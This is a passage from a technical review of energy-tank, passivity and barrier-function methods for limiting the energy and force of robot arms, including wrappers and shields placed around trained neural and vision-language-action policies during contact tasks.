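In that simulation, the energy limit rose when the body part changed. If the limit had fallen from 2.5 to 1.6 J while the arm had the full 2.5 J, the arm would have had to brake to remove 0.9 J. Benzi and colleagues leave both a proof for such switches and tests on a real robot to future work.

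A larger problem with their extension to contact is that it is active at the contact port, although Benzi and colleagues present it as passive. When the arm loses energy to its surroundings, the software adds the same amount to the tank so that a collision doesn't leave the robot short of energy for its task. This keeps the sum $H+T$ constant and preserves the limit on kinetic energy, but passivity requires the sum to fall when energy leaves through the contact port. If the arm pushes a person's hand with 100 N at 0.1 m/s, it delivers 10 W and the tank recovers 10 W, so the push can continue indefinitely. The kinetic energy limit protects the person in an impact but doesn't prevent such a push.

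Benzi and colleagues worked from the 2016 text of ISO/TS 15066 and the 2011 editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. In 2025, ISO replaced those editions and incorporated the material on collaborative work from ISO/TS 15066 into the new ISO 10218-2. A designer using such a tank today should take the contact limits from the 2025 standard. A passivity proof does not by itself show that a robot meets those limits.

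### Barrier functions

A more general way to add limits is to use a barrier function. This is a function $b$ of the system's state that is non-negative wherever the designer allows the system to be. A filter changes the command as little as possible while ensuring that

$$\dot b\;\ge\;-\varphi(b),$$

where $\varphi$ is an increasing function with $\varphi(0)=0$. As $b$ approaches zero, it has to fall more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative. Suppose $b$ is the distance to a wall and $\varphi(b)=2b$, in units of metres and seconds. The hand may then approach at 0.2 m/s from a distance of 10 cm, but only at 0.02 m/s from 1 cm.

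Such a filter normally needs a model of how commands change $b$. Michel and colleagues avoid this by applying barrier functions to the tank, whose equations the designer writes and therefore knows exactly. Their tank has a level $s$ that obeys

$$\ddot s=k_f\,(u-\dot s),$$

where $u$ is the power flowing into the tank and is negative when the controller uses energy. In every control period, the software finds the $u$ closest to what the controller requests that keeps $s\ge\varepsilon$ and $\dot s\ge-P_{\max}$. It then scales the command to match. The energy limit and the flow limit thus produce a single scaling factor that changes smoothly.

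The equation makes $\dot s$ follow the true power with a slight delay, so $s$ differs from its exact value by $\dot s/k_f$. With $P_{\max}=0.6$ W and $k_f=100$ per second, the gain Michel and colleagues used, the tank's recorded energy can exceed the exact value by at most 6 mJ. Passivity holds if the reserve $\varepsilon$ is larger than this error, that is, if $k_f>P_{\max}/\varepsilon$.

In one test, a seven-joint KUKA arm pressed down on a surface with 10 N while moving sideways, then suddenly lost contact. Without the tank, the arm accelerated quickly and hit the table. With the tank, the flow limit of 0.6 W slowed the arm, and it came to a smooth stop when the usable energy ran out. The tank started at 10 J, but its lower limit was 9.5 J, so only 0.5 J was available. A tank's nominal level is therefore a poor measure of how strict it is.

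In a second test, the software raised the arm's stiffness during the motion, which adds energy. The new tank stayed within its limits of 4.5 J for energy and 4.5 W for power. An earlier tank by Capelli, Secchi and Sabattini, whose barrier function covered only energy, exceeded the power limit. The new tank's peak power was roughly half that of an ordinary on-off gate because it began to reduce the command before the tank was empty.

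The third test limited the arm's kinetic energy to 0.5 J by recalculating the flow limit in each control period of length $\Delta t$:

$$P_{\max}(k)=\frac{0.5\ \text{J}-H_k}{\Delta t}.$$

The kinetic energy stayed below 0.5 J, but the power exceeded its limit for a few instants because the barrier method assumes constant limits. The formula also limits power abruptly. At 500 control periods per second, an arm with 0.4 J of kinetic energy may still draw 50 W.

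Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024), in *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*, apply the barrier to the robot's kinetic energy instead of a tank. Ignoring friction and gravity, the condition for a limit $\bar H$ is

$$\tau^\top\dot q\;\le\;\varphi(\bar H-H).$$

With a limit of 0.5 J and $\varphi(b)=10b$, an arm that carries 0.4 J may draw only 1 W, so the restriction starts much earlier. The correction acts as a damper, as it does in the nearest-command rule for tanks. The filter therefore works with any controller, including a neural policy, and can only take energy out of the robot. But calculating $H$ requires the arm's inertia, which the tank of Benzi and colleagues does not need.

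### Keeping the robot out of places

The force that enforces a position limit, by contrast, can add energy. Hjorth, Lachner and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling passivity for Cartesian workspace restrictions*, studied virtual walls that push parts of an arm away from forbidden areas. If a wall returns energy to a departing link faster than the arm's damping removes it, the controller is no longer passive.

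Hjorth and colleagues compared two remedies. The first gives the walls their own tank, with a flow limit of 0.175 W. Separating it from the task's tank keeps the walls from using up the task's energy, and keeps energy that the walls absorb from powering an active task command. The second uses no tank. It caps the walls' power at 0.25 W and switches off any wall that is adding energy whenever the controller as a whole would put out net energy.

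They tested both remedies on a KUKA arm that was pulling a part out of a fixture. When the pull reached 62 N, the gripper opened to imitate a broken part, and the arm sprang back towards a virtual wall. A person then pushed two links hard into the walls. With both remedies, the links stayed out of the forbidden areas and the system remained passive. The flow limits did not weaken this protection, since they reduce a wall's force only while the link is moving out. When the person held a link deep inside a wall's field, the energy flow changed direction rapidly, and the second remedy caused small oscillations.

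Hjorth and colleagues found it hard to choose limits for the walls' tank, because nobody can predict how often or how hard a person will push. They started it at 15 J with a minimum of 0.5 J. Even at the flow limit of 0.175 W, the tank would take about 83 seconds to drain to that minimum, but the test lasted about 28. Only the flow limit constrained the energy during the test, so the test provides no evidence about the tank's minimum.

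Barrier filters for position raise the same problem, and Califano derived conditions under which they preserve passivity in *Passivity-Preserving Safety-Critical Control using Control Barrier Functions* (2023). Maiani, Baldisseri and Pietrabissa (2026), in *A Machine Learning approach to passivity-preserving safety-critical control*, state the condition in a general form. Suppose the robot and its original controller are passive with a storage function $V$ and dissipate power $d(x)\ge0$ in state $x$. The filter adds a correction $u_f$ to the command. If $y$ is the output at the port and $\nu$ is any further input there, the energy balance becomes

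$$\dot V=-d(x)+y^\top u_f+y^\top\nu.$$

This satisfies the passivity inequality at the port $(\nu,y)$ as long as

$$y^\top u_f\;\le\;d(x).$$

The power that the filter adds must not exceed the power that the robot already dissipates. A correction that brakes the robot always meets this limit because its power is negative. If the hand moves at 0.1 m/s and damping of 20 N·s/m dissipates 0.2 W, the filter may push in the direction of motion with at most 2 N.

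Maiani and colleagues train a neural network to reshape a given barrier function so that the filter meets this condition and stays within the motors' limits. The new barrier can only shrink the allowed region. In simulations of a cart-pole and a two-joint arm, the filter kept to the position limits and preserved passivity. Training penalises violations at sampled states, so it does not prove that the condition holds everywhere.

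The condition assumes that the original controller is passive with a known storage function, which a neural policy usually does not provide. A tank can supply the missing storage function, but the designer then has to decide whether the tank or the position filter acts last. If the filter comes before the tank, the tank accounts for the filter's corrections but may cut them off when it runs low. If the filter comes after the tank, its corrections always reach the motors, but the tank does not count the energy they add. There is no conflict as long as braking alone can enforce the limit and the gate lets braking commands through. But when the robot has to move out of the way of an approaching person, it needs energy that the policy may already have used up. A separate reserve, like the one Hjorth and colleagues gave their walls, keeps energy available for that movement.

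## Wrapping a trained neural policy from the outside

A tank gives a neural policy the storage function it lacks. The tank's passivity proof holds for any commanded torque $w$, so the designer doesn't need to know the policy's weights, training data or image inputs. A different network would change how fast the tank drains, but not the proof. Zanella and colleagues use this to wrap policies that other people trained. The wrapper only needs to be able to read and block the torques sent to the motors.

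### The sampled tank

The tank's account has to work from samples, like the haptic observer's position-based sum. Suppose the torque stays at $w_k$ throughout control period $k$, while the joints move from $q_k$ to $q_{k+1}$. The work of the motors in that period is

$$W_k=\int w_k^\top\dot q\,dt=w_k^\top\!\int\dot q\,dt=w_k^\top(q_{k+1}-q_k).$$

As with that sum, the result is exact because the torque is constant, whatever the length of the period or the motion within it.

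Stramigioli, Secchi and colleagues (2005), in *Sampled Data Systems Passivity and Discrete Port-Hamiltonian Systems*, proved this equality and pointed out that the account misses energy delivered and returned within one sample period. Suppose a joint turns forward by 0.02 rad under 50 N·m and returns within the same period. The motor delivers 1 J and takes it back, so the account shows zero. If the tank held only 0.5 J, the controller briefly used energy it did not have, although the account is correct again at the next reading.

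Zanella and colleagues update the tank's level $T_k$ with their one-way rule:

$$T_{k+1}=T_k-\max(0,\,W_k).$$

They prove that in every period

$$(E_{k+1}+T_{k+1})-(E_k+T_k)\;\le\;\int F^\top\dot x\,dt,$$

where $E$ is the arm's mechanical energy and the right side is the energy that enters through contact. The proof has three steps.

1. Integrate the arm's power balance over the period. This gives $E_{k+1}-E_k=W_k+\int F^\top\dot x\,dt-R_k$, where $R_k\ge0$ is the friction loss.
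2. Add the change in the tank, $-\max(0,W_k)$.
3. The difference $W_k-\max(0,W_k)$ is zero when the motors do positive work and negative when they brake. Since neither this term nor $-R_k$ can be positive, dropping both leaves the inequality.

For example, if the motors do 3 J of work on the arm and friction removes 0.5 J, the arm gains 2.5 J and the tank loses 3 J, so their combined energy falls by 0.5 J. If the motors instead absorb 2 J and friction again removes 0.5 J, the tank's energy stays the same and the combined energy falls by 2.5 J.

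The inequality would still hold if the tank energy $T_k$ became negative, so passivity also depends on the gate, which sends zero torque once $T_k$ falls to the threshold $\varepsilon$.

The rule adds up the work of all joints before it discards negative values. If one motor delivers 3 J while another absorbs 2 J, the tank loses only 1 J. The rule also offsets positive and negative work within each update period. A joint that delivers 1 J and takes it back within 20 ms drains nothing from the tank at 50 updates per second, but can drain 1 J at 1,000 updates per second. A designer therefore has to measure the budget at the update rate the wrapper will use.

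### The door-opening experiment

Zanella and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulation of a seven-joint Franka Emika Panda arm that opens a door by turning its handle. The door's location changes at random between episodes. They used a trained policy available online and left it unchanged. The policy sets target joint velocities 50 times per second, and a proportional controller converts the velocity error into torque.

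They set the energy budget to the task energy estimated from 100 undisturbed episodes. They then applied an external force field to the arm, strong enough to empty a tank with that budget. They report that the disturbed policy could use an unbounded amount of energy without the wrapper, but that its energy use stayed limited with it. "Unbounded" is an extrapolation, since the episode length listed in their settings is 500 steps, or ten seconds.

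The experiment shows that someone can add the wrapper to another team's network without retraining it. It is weaker evidence about protection, because Zanella and colleagues chose a force that would empty the tank, and the gate blocks all torque when the tank is empty, so the limit on motor energy follows from the arithmetic. They did not report whether the disturbed arm opened the door, how it moved after the cut-off or how hard it pressed on the handle. An arm that loses torque halfway through turning a handle probably leaves the door shut. They also did not run new undisturbed episodes to see how often the budget would interrupt normal work. In the journal version, they wrote that they were still working towards tests on real robots.

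### Torque and position on a real arm

The theorem assumes constant torque within each period, but an inner controller can change the torque many times between policy commands. According to the documentation of robosuite, the simulation framework used for the door task, its controllers recalculate the torque several times for each policy command as the arm's state changes.

An account that uses only one torque per policy command can therefore miss energy. Suppose a joint is moving at its target speed of 1 rad/s, so the torque is zero when the period starts. An obstacle then slows the joint to 0.5 rad/s, and the inner controller responds with 25 N·m. Over 20 ms the motor delivers 0.25 J, but the account records nothing. To avoid this, the wrapper has to update the account at the inner controller's rate, which is straightforward on some arms. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*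 describes an interface that accepts torque commands and returns joint measurements 1,000 times per second.

Other software may alter the torque before it reaches the motors. The learnsyslab documentation for its robot controllers describes a final step that can add friction compensation, gravity compensation and joint-limit avoidance, and then clamps the torque and its rate of change. If the rate limit is 1 N·m per millisecond and the policy switches from pushing with 50 N·m to braking with 50 N·m, the torque takes 50 ms to reach zero. At 1 rad/s the motor delivers another 1.25 J in that time, while an energy account based on the policy's command records only braking. The account should therefore use the torque after this final step. The rate limit also delays the gate's own cut-off.

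The robot may add torque internally that the wrapper cannot measure. Franka's torque interface, for example, adds its own compensation for gravity and friction. Perfect gravity compensation makes the arm behave as if it were weightless, and the proof then works with kinetic energy in place of $E$. But if the compensation includes a 2 kg object in the gripper, it also supplies the 9.8 J needed to lift that object half a metre, and the tank does not record this. Errors in friction compensation are worse. If a joint has 4 N·m of friction and the software adds 5 N·m in the direction of motion, the joint gains 1 W at 1 rad/s even when the policy's torque is zero.

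A torque sensor can reveal such differences, but torque and position must be measured on the same side of the gears. Zanella and colleagues assume a position sensor at the motor. If the gears flex, the motor can turn while the arm stands still. Multiplying motor torque by the arm's movement would then give zero, even though the motor has stored energy in the gears.

A constant error in the position reading cancels because the energy account uses only differences between readings. A frozen reading is dangerous because the software calculates zero movement and therefore zero work. The tank then stays full however much energy the motors deliver, so the wrapper needs an independent check on the sensor.

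Noise causes the opposite problem in a one-way tank. Suppose an arm holds a load still with 50 N·m, and its position reading switches every millisecond between two values 0.0001 rad apart. Each upward switch drains 5 mJ from the tank, and the downward ones return nothing. The tank loses 2.5 J per second, so if it starts with 50 J, it is empty in 20 seconds even though the arm has not moved. In a two-way tank, the errors cancel. With a one-way tank, the software can ignore reversals as small as the flicker and still count slow movement in one direction.

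### Energy spent before the gate closes

The gate checks the tank at the start of a period, but the exact account is available only at the end. A motor that applies 50 N·m at 1 rad/s over a 20 ms sample delivers

$$50\times1\times0.02=1\ \text{J}.$$

If the tank starts the period just above its threshold, it ends the period almost 1 J below that threshold. For comparison, Benzi and colleagues list a limit of 1.6 J for an impact to the chest.

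The overdraft can be larger if the joint speeds up. With an inertia of 0.5 kg·m² and nothing resisting it, the joint in this example accelerates from 1 to 3 rad/s within the 20 ms. It turns 0.04 rad instead of 0.02 rad, so the motor delivers 2 J.

With a one-way tank and Zanella and colleagues' strict gate, this can happen only once per filling, because the tank cannot recover after the gate closes. The policy's total positive work is at most $T_0-\varepsilon$ plus the most it can deliver in one period. A designer can calculate that amount from the torque limits and the greatest possible joint movement in one period, and use it to set a safe threshold.

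Before sending a command, a gate can also estimate the energy the motor will deliver, as the scaling rule in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* does. The estimate assumes constant speed, so in the example it is 1 J when the motor will deliver 2 J. The method then subtracts the estimate from the tank, so it never deducts the other joule. It would be safer to use the prediction to limit the command and the measured movement to update the tank.

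A faster wrapper reduces both errors. With a period of 1 ms, the same joint uses 0.0525 J, compared with a predicted 0.05 J. A policy that issues commands at 50 Hz can therefore benefit from a wrapper that runs at 1,000 Hz.

### What the arm does after the cut-off

The effect of commanding zero torque depends on whether the robot compensates for gravity. In one of Franka's example programs, which commands zero torque at every joint, the robot still compensates for gravity, so the arm floats. Without that compensation, the arm falls. If the centre of mass of a 10 kg arm drops by half a metre, gravity does 49 J of work on it.

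A floating arm can also fall if it carries a load that the gravity compensation does not include. Suppose the load is 2 kg and the arm's effective mass at the hand is 5 kg. After falling half a metre, the hand and load move at about 1.7 m/s, with 9.8 J of kinetic energy. The fall does not violate passivity, because the energy was already stored in the raised load. The gripper needs separate treatment, since removing its torque could drop the object.

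Braking is the safer response when the arm is moving fast. Damping takes energy out of the arm without drawing any from the tank. For training on a physical robot, Zanella and colleagues propose braking the joints instead of sending zero torque when the tank runs empty.

Once the arm is slow, a virtual spring and damper can hold it in place. If the software anchors the spring at the arm's current position, the spring starts unstretched and adds no energy. As long as the anchor and stiffness stay fixed, this fallback controller is passive. With a stiffness of 500 N/m, the arm would sag about 4 cm under the 2 kg load instead of falling. *Design of an Energy-Aware Cartesian Impedance Controller for Collaborative Disassembly* (2023) uses a related fallback. When the controller's energy tank is empty, the software cannot raise the gains again after an interaction, so it runs as an ordinary impedance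 controller with constant gains.

A soft hold is also better than locked brakes if the arm has trapped someone's hand, because locked joints could keep it trapped. With a soft hold, the new spring exerts no force at first, and the person can push the arm back 5 cm with about 25 N.

Even a soft hold may be wrong for a machine that a person wears. *ATP* (2026) describes an upper-limb exoskeleton that normally tracks a desired torque between itself and the wearer. When a joint's tank runs empty, the controller relaxes that goal. In a test that began with the elbow's tank nearly empty, the exoskeleton compensated only for its own dynamics and cable friction, so it could follow the wearer's arm.

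Restarting the policy after a refill is also risky. When Mühlbauer and colleagues switched on a virtual spring with energy available in the tank, the robot immediately moved quickly towards the target. A policy that kept running during the cut-off could cause a similar jump if its target has moved far from the arm. The supervisor should therefore restart the policy from the arm's current state and raise the torque gradually.

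### An empty tank as an alarm

The false-alarm rate of about 1% calculated earlier for a budget based on 100 normal episodes no longer holds if the joints are colder or the policy moves from simulation to a real arm. The episodes also need to be successful, because a single run in which the policy struggled with the handle could raise the budget for all later runs.

Research on other alarms shows that such a calibration reveals little about missed failures. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) monitored learned policies on four surgical tasks. Their detector scores how far camera images depart from the motion it predicts. They set its threshold at the highest score in 19 successful runs, which in theory limits false alarms to 5% of normal runs.

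With a camera on the robot's wrist, the detector gave false alarms in 2.5% of 80 successful runs and caught 95.6% of 320 failures. With a fixed camera and the same calibration rule, it gave no false alarms but caught only 46.2% of the failures. The calibration controls false alarms, but how many failures the detector catches depends on whether the signal changes when something goes wrong.

The wrist detector also caught 98.7% of the failures the researchers induced but only 87.8% of those that occurred naturally. This gap is a reason to be cautious about the door experiment, where the only disturbance was a force chosen to empty the tank.

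An energy alarm probably misses several kinds of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) distinguishes failures in which a policy's actions become inconsistent over time from those in which the task stops progressing. A robot that waits in front of the door uses little energy and may never empty its tank. A time limit would catch this. The alarm can also miss an outside push. As Benzi and colleagues note, pushing a robot in its direction of motion can raise its kinetic energy above the intended limit. If the motors resist the push, they do negative work, which a one-way tank does not count.

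Even when a failure uses extra energy, the alarm may come late. *Energy-Regularized Imitation Learning for Force- and Work-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (Otani, Taketsugu and Ukita, 2026) reports an average of 208.8 J of mechanical work for a learned policy across 12 simulated tasks. Suppose normal runs of one such task use between 150 and 210 J, and the tank holds 210 J to avoid interrupting them. A fault in a 150 J run could then use an extra 60 J before emptying the tank, enough to accelerate a 10 kg arm from rest to about 3.5 m/s.

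An alarm could trigger earlier if it compared the energy used so far with the normal amount at that point in the task. For example, if no normal run has used more than 5 J in the first two seconds, a run that uses 6 J in that time would set off the alarm. *FailureSpot* (2026) applies a similar time-varying threshold, derived from successful runs, to its own failure scores. Varying the threshold over time does not always improve detection. When Huang and colleagues replaced their constant threshold with a time-varying one, false alarms with the wrist camera fell from 2.5% to zero, but detection fell from 95.6% to 87.5%.

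The warning and the cut-off can also have different thresholds. For a task that normally uses at most 50 J, the wrapper could alert a supervisor at 50 J and cut the torque at 60 J. The extra 10 J weakens the energy limit but gives the supervisor time to bring a loaded arm to a controlled stop.

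## Policies that set stiffness and damping instead of force

Many policies for contact tasks choose the settings of an impedance controller, which then calculates the torque. *CompVLA* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of erasing a whiteboard. The arm has to be stiff along the board to follow the wiping path, but soft perpendicular to it, so that a small position error doesn't produce a large force. The policy outputs a stiffness for each axis and shifts the target slightly into the surface so that the arm presses on it. Across three contact tasks, it succeeded 67.1% of the time on average, compared with 31.5% for the model it was built on, which outputs only motion. In a smaller test, the robot tipped over a box in seven of ten trials with variable stiffness and four of ten with fixed stiffness.

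The stability proof that Kim and colleagues cite for this type of controller assumes fixed gains and no contact force, and neither assumption holds when the policy changes the stiffness during contact.

### How a changing spring creates energy

A stretched spring stores $\tfrac12Kx^2$, so if the software raises the stiffness by $\Delta K$ while the hand stays still, the stored energy rises by $\tfrac12\Delta K\,x^2$. Going from 300 to 1,000 N/m at a displacement of 3 cm adds

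$$\tfrac12\times700\times0.03^2=0.315\ \text{J}.$$

Nothing touching the hand supplied this energy, since the hand did not move. The motors deliver it when the spring pulls the hand back.

That is a small amount, but a policy can add energy on every swing. Suppose the hand oscillates without friction, and the policy raises the stiffness to 1,000 N/m at each end of the swing and lowers it to 300 N/m in the middle. The decrease removes no energy because the spring is unstretched there. Each increase multiplies the energy by 1,000/300, so 0.135 J becomes 0.45 J, then 1.5 J, then 5 J. A controller that kept either stiffness fixed would be passive.

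Ferraguti, Preda and colleagues (2015), in *An Energy Tank-Based Interactive Control Architecture for Autonomous and Teleoperated Robotic Surgery*, derive the full energy balance. Along one axis, let $x$ be the hand's displacement from its target and $v$ the rate at which that displacement changes. If the controller makes the hand behave like a mass $M$ with damping $D$ and stiffness $K$, the stored energy $V$ changes at the rate

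$$\dot V=Fv+\tfrac12\dot K x^2+\tfrac12\dot M v^2-Dv^2.$$

Raising the simulated mass also adds energy if the hand is moving. Damping can offset both terms, but it removes no energy when $v=0$. A controller that relies on damping alone therefore cannot stiffen a stretched spring while the hand is still. When Mühlbauer and colleagues tested their storage-free method against a hard surface, the commanded jump in stiffness had no effect for about two seconds, and then the stiffness rose gradually.

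Energy can also rise when the stiffness values stay the same but their axes turn. *Imp-ACT* (Zanetti, Sirintuna and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy that predicts one stiffness for the direction of motion, while the controller keeps the other directions soft. Suppose these values are 1,000 and 300 N/m, and the hand is 3 cm off its path to one side. If the motion turns by 90 degrees towards that side, the stiff axis lines up with the error and the spring gains the same 0.315 J. A wrapper that checked only the predicted stiffness would not detect this increase.

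### A tank for variable stiffness

Ferraguti, Secchi and Fantuzzi (2013), in *A Tank-Based Approach to Impedance Control with Variable Stiffness*, used a tank to supply the extra energy. They wanted a robot to imitate a surgeon who changes the stiffness of their arm as a needle crosses different layers of tissue. Bhole (2018), in *Energy based approach for Variable Impedance Control of Robotic Manipulators*, restates their equations. The stiffness is the sum of a constant part $K_c$ and a variable part $K_v(t)$, and only the variable part draws on the tank. Along one axis,

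$$M\dot v+Dv+K_cx=F-K_vx,\qquad \dot T=\sigma Dv^2+K_v\,x\,v.$$

The tank stores the energy that damping removes until the tank reaches its upper limit, when $\sigma$ switches from one to zero. The term $K_vxv$ is negative when the hand moves back towards its target, so the tank supplies the energy for the variable spring's work. In the example, $K_c$ is 300 N/m and $K_v$ jumps from zero to 700 N/m when the hand is 3 cm from its target. The jump itself takes no energy from the tank, but the tank loses 0.315 J as the spring returns the hand to its target. If the spring is already stiff when a person pushes the hand out, the tank first gains 0.315 J and then loses the same amount as the hand returns.

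To prove passivity, take the storage function $W=\tfrac12Mv^2+\tfrac12K_cx^2+T$. The terms in $K_v$ cancel, which leaves

$$\dot W=Fv-(1-\sigma)Dv^2\;\le\;Fv.$$

The stiffness profile can therefore be anything as long as the tank has energy. When the tank runs low, the software drops the variable part and keeps $K_c$. At a displacement of 3 cm, the spring force falls from 30 to 9 N. The arm still holds its position softly, but the sudden loss of force could happen during a puncture. Ferraguti and colleagues suggested in 2015 that the controller could temporarily raise its damping to collect more energy, though this makes the motion sluggish.

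In *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization*, Dinc, Daş and colleagues (2026) ran the 2013 tank on a seven-joint arm while the desired stiffness jumped repeatedly between 400 and 600 N/m. After about 15 seconds, the tank held too little energy for the increases and did not recover enough between them, so the arm stayed less stiff than commanded.

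Their alternative lowers the simulated mass whenever the stiffness rises, instead of using a tank. This makes $\tfrac12\dot Mv^2$ negative and offsets the added spring energy. With this method the arm followed the whole profile. However, the mass term also vanishes at $v=0$, so the method cannot stiffen a stretched spring held at constant length. The target moved continuously in the tests, which made that situation less likely. The method also requires measuring the contact force. A tank can supply the energy for stiffening at any speed, which is useful for a policy that has to press harder on a surface it is already touching.

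### Slow models and fast contact

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text, then train it further on recorded robot demonstrations. The resulting policy can follow an instruction such as "plug in the blue connector" without a separate program for finding the connector. Kim and colleagues note that most VLAs, unlike their own, output only target motion and leave stiffness to the controller. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026) uses a separate vision-language model to guide stiffness for an existing VLA.

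These models are large, and they run slowly compared with how fast contact forces change. The policy of Zanetti and colleagues is much smaller than a typical VLA and predicts stiffness at 50 Hz, while the robot's control interface runs at 1,000 Hz. *PaCo-VLA*, published in June 2026, uses OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters. *PaCo-VLA* waits up to 0.2 seconds for the model's output and treats a proposal as out of date after 0.3 seconds. The low-level controller runs at 250 Hz, so 75 control periods can pass before a proposal expires. The system classes a force rising at 6,000 N/s as an impact. At that rate, the force reaches the system's hard limit of 25 N for sideways force in about 4 ms, or one control period.

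*PaCo-VLA* therefore does not let the model command motion directly. The model proposes which object to act on, which stage the task has reached, and a mass, damping and stiffness for each of six axes. The stage selects a ready-made motion. An admittance controller measures the contact force, calculates how the proposed mass, spring and damper would move under it, and moves the robot accordingly. The shield sits between the model and this controller and applies the same rules to every proposal. *PaCo-VLA* keeps OpenVLA's weights fixed and trains only a small additional network of 2.57 million parameters, using 30 demonstrations.

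### The shield, step by step

The software first checks that a proposal is recent, contains only finite numbers and matches the current task. If the proposal fails this check, the software substitutes a recovery proposal with lower stiffness and more damping, and the task does not advance to its next stage. The shield then processes whichever proposal it receives.

It first clips each value to a fixed range. The default ranges are 0.1 to 10 for mass, 5 to 500 for damping, and 0 to 2,000 for stiffness, presumably in SI units, so a proposed stiffness of 2,500 N/m becomes 2,000 N/m.

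Next comes a damping margin. The energy balance above shows that a growing mass adds $\tfrac12\dot Mv^2$ while damping removes $Dv^2$. For each axis, the shield requires

$$2D-\frac{M-M_{\text{old}}}{\Delta t}\;\ge\;2d_{\text{margin}},$$

with $d_{\text{margin}}=2$. Suppose an axis has a mass of 1 kg, a damping of 50 N·s/m and a stiffness of 300 N/m, and the model proposes 2 kg, 50 N·s/m and 1,000 N/m. Adding 1 kg in one 4 ms period is a rate of 250 kg/s, so the damping has to be at least 127 N·s/m. The shield raises it to that value. If the required damping exceeded the limit of 500, the shield would reduce the increase in mass instead. Stiffness does not appear in this condition, so the margin allows any stiffness jump within the clipping range.

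The energy tank deals with stiffness. It starts at 10 J and must stay between 0.5 and 20 J. In each period it gains the energy that the simulated damper removes, then pays for any increase in mass or stiffness. The charge is

$$A=\tfrac12\sum_i\Delta M_i^+\,\bar v_i^{\,2}+\tfrac12\sum_i\Delta K_i^+\,\bar x_i^{\,2},$$

where the plus sign means that only increases count. The bars mark upper bounds on speed and displacement, so the tank pays for the worst case and not for the current state. If the bounds are 0.1 m/s and 3 cm, the example costs 0.005 J for the mass and 0.315 J for the stiffness. The shield multiplies the total by a safety factor $\alpha$ of 1.2, which gives 0.384 J. A tank at 10 J could pay for 24 such changes without a refill. Damping of 100 N·s/m at 0.05 m/s supplies 0.25 W, so refilling the tank for one more would take about 1.5 seconds.

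If the tank cannot afford the full change, the shield makes a fraction of it:

$$\beta=\min\!\Big(1,\;\frac{T-T_{\min}}{\alpha A}\Big).$$

When the tank holds 0.192 J above its minimum, $\beta$ is 0.5. The axis then gets a mass of 1.5 kg, a damping of 88.5 N·s/m and a stiffness of 650 N/m, and the tank ends at its minimum.

A drawback of this scaling is that the same $\beta$ multiplies every change in the proposal. If the tank is at its minimum and the model proposes to stiffen one axis and soften another, the shield blocks nearly all of both changes, even though softening requires no energy and may protect the object. Scaling only the increases in mass and stiffness would avoid this without breaking the energy proof. Recovery proposals always pass in full because they contain no such increases.

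### The proof and its assumptions

*PaCo-VLA* proves in its appendix that the simulated energy and the tank together are passive for any proposal. Let $V$ be the energy of the simulated mass and spring, and $P_D$ the energy the damper removes in one period.

1. While the old settings apply, $V$ rises by at most $Fv\,\Delta t-P_D+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ allows for numerical error.
2. Switching to the new settings raises $V$ by at most $\beta A$.
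3. The tank gains at most $P_D$ and pays $\alpha\beta A$.

Adding these gives

$$\Delta(V+T)\;\le\;Fv\,\Delta t+\epsilon-(\alpha-1)\beta A\;\le\;Fv\,\Delta t+\epsilon.$$

None of these steps uses the damping margin, because the tank already pays for added mass.

The proof assumes that displacement and speed stay within the bounds used to calculate how much energy to deduct from the tank. If a person pushes the robot's hand out to 6 cm when the bound is 3 cm, raising the stiffness from 300 to 1,000 N/m adds 1.26 J, but the tank loses only 0.378 J. The proof also assumes that the six axes are independent, so it does not cover the rotational axes of Zanetti and colleagues' controller. The numerical error can also accumulate, and the theorem does not limit the total. At 250 Hz, an error of 0.1 mJ per period would add up to 90 J in an hour.

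In step 1, the team assumes that the controller is passive, apart from $\epsilon$, whenever its settings stay fixed. But a digital spring with a fixed stiffness can generate energy, as with the sampled virtual wall, and a real arm follows the simulated motion with some delay. An engineer would have to establish passivity under fixed settings separately for each robot.

The choice of port determines what the guarantee covers. In *PaCo-VLA*, $v$ is the hand's velocity relative to a reference that the task moves. If the reference and the hand both move at 0.1 m/s while the hand pushes an object with 20 N, the relative velocity is zero, so the account records no power. The object still receives 2 W for as long as the motion continues. The theorem limits the energy from changing the settings, but not the work done by moving the reference. The proofs by Ferraguti and colleagues and by Dinc and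 colleagues also use relative velocity. A tank at the motor port would count this work, but it requires the joint torques, which outside software cannot set on many position-controlled robots.

### What the experiments attribute to the shield

*PaCo-VLA* generated 1,000 adversarial proposals and checked whether the resulting settings kept the damping margin. None broke the margin with the shield's projection, compared with 50.5% without it. This confirms that the code does what the algebra requires, but it is weak evidence about behavior in contact because the test involved no task and the margin ignores stiffness.

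The team then compared six controllers in simulated connector insertions, with 192 matched trials each.

| Controller | Task success | Within safety limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed admittance | 0% | 97.9% |
| Rule-based admittance | 25.5% | 100% |
| Passivity observer | 25.0% | 99.0% |
| Energy tank | 26.0% | 99.5% |
| Force scheduling | 0% | 95.8% |
| *PaCo-VLA* | 31.8% | 95.3% |

*PaCo-VLA* completed 61 insertions, and the plain tank completed 50. If the trials were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five, so the advantage is uncertain.

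The safety result is clearer. *PaCo-VLA* broke a limit in nine trials and rule-based admittance in none. The safety rate covers both passivity and contact force, and no controller violated passivity, so all nine failures must have been force or torque violations. The results do not show why the learned proposals led to more of these violations, but the shield's settings allow them. At the maximum stiffness of 2,000 N/m, a displacement of 12.5 mm produces 25 N, the hard limit for sideways force, and stores only 0.16 J. As with energy budgets, a controller can be passive and still press too hard. A separate force monitor slows or stops the robot, but only after the force has risen.

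In another comparison, the safety projection made policies that command actions directly safer but did not noticeably improve their task success. For OpenVLA, it raised the share of trials within the limits from 73.1% to 82.7%, while task success went from zero to 0.75%. For $\pi_{0.5}$, another VLA, that share rose from 87.5% to 95.8% and task success stayed at 26.4%.

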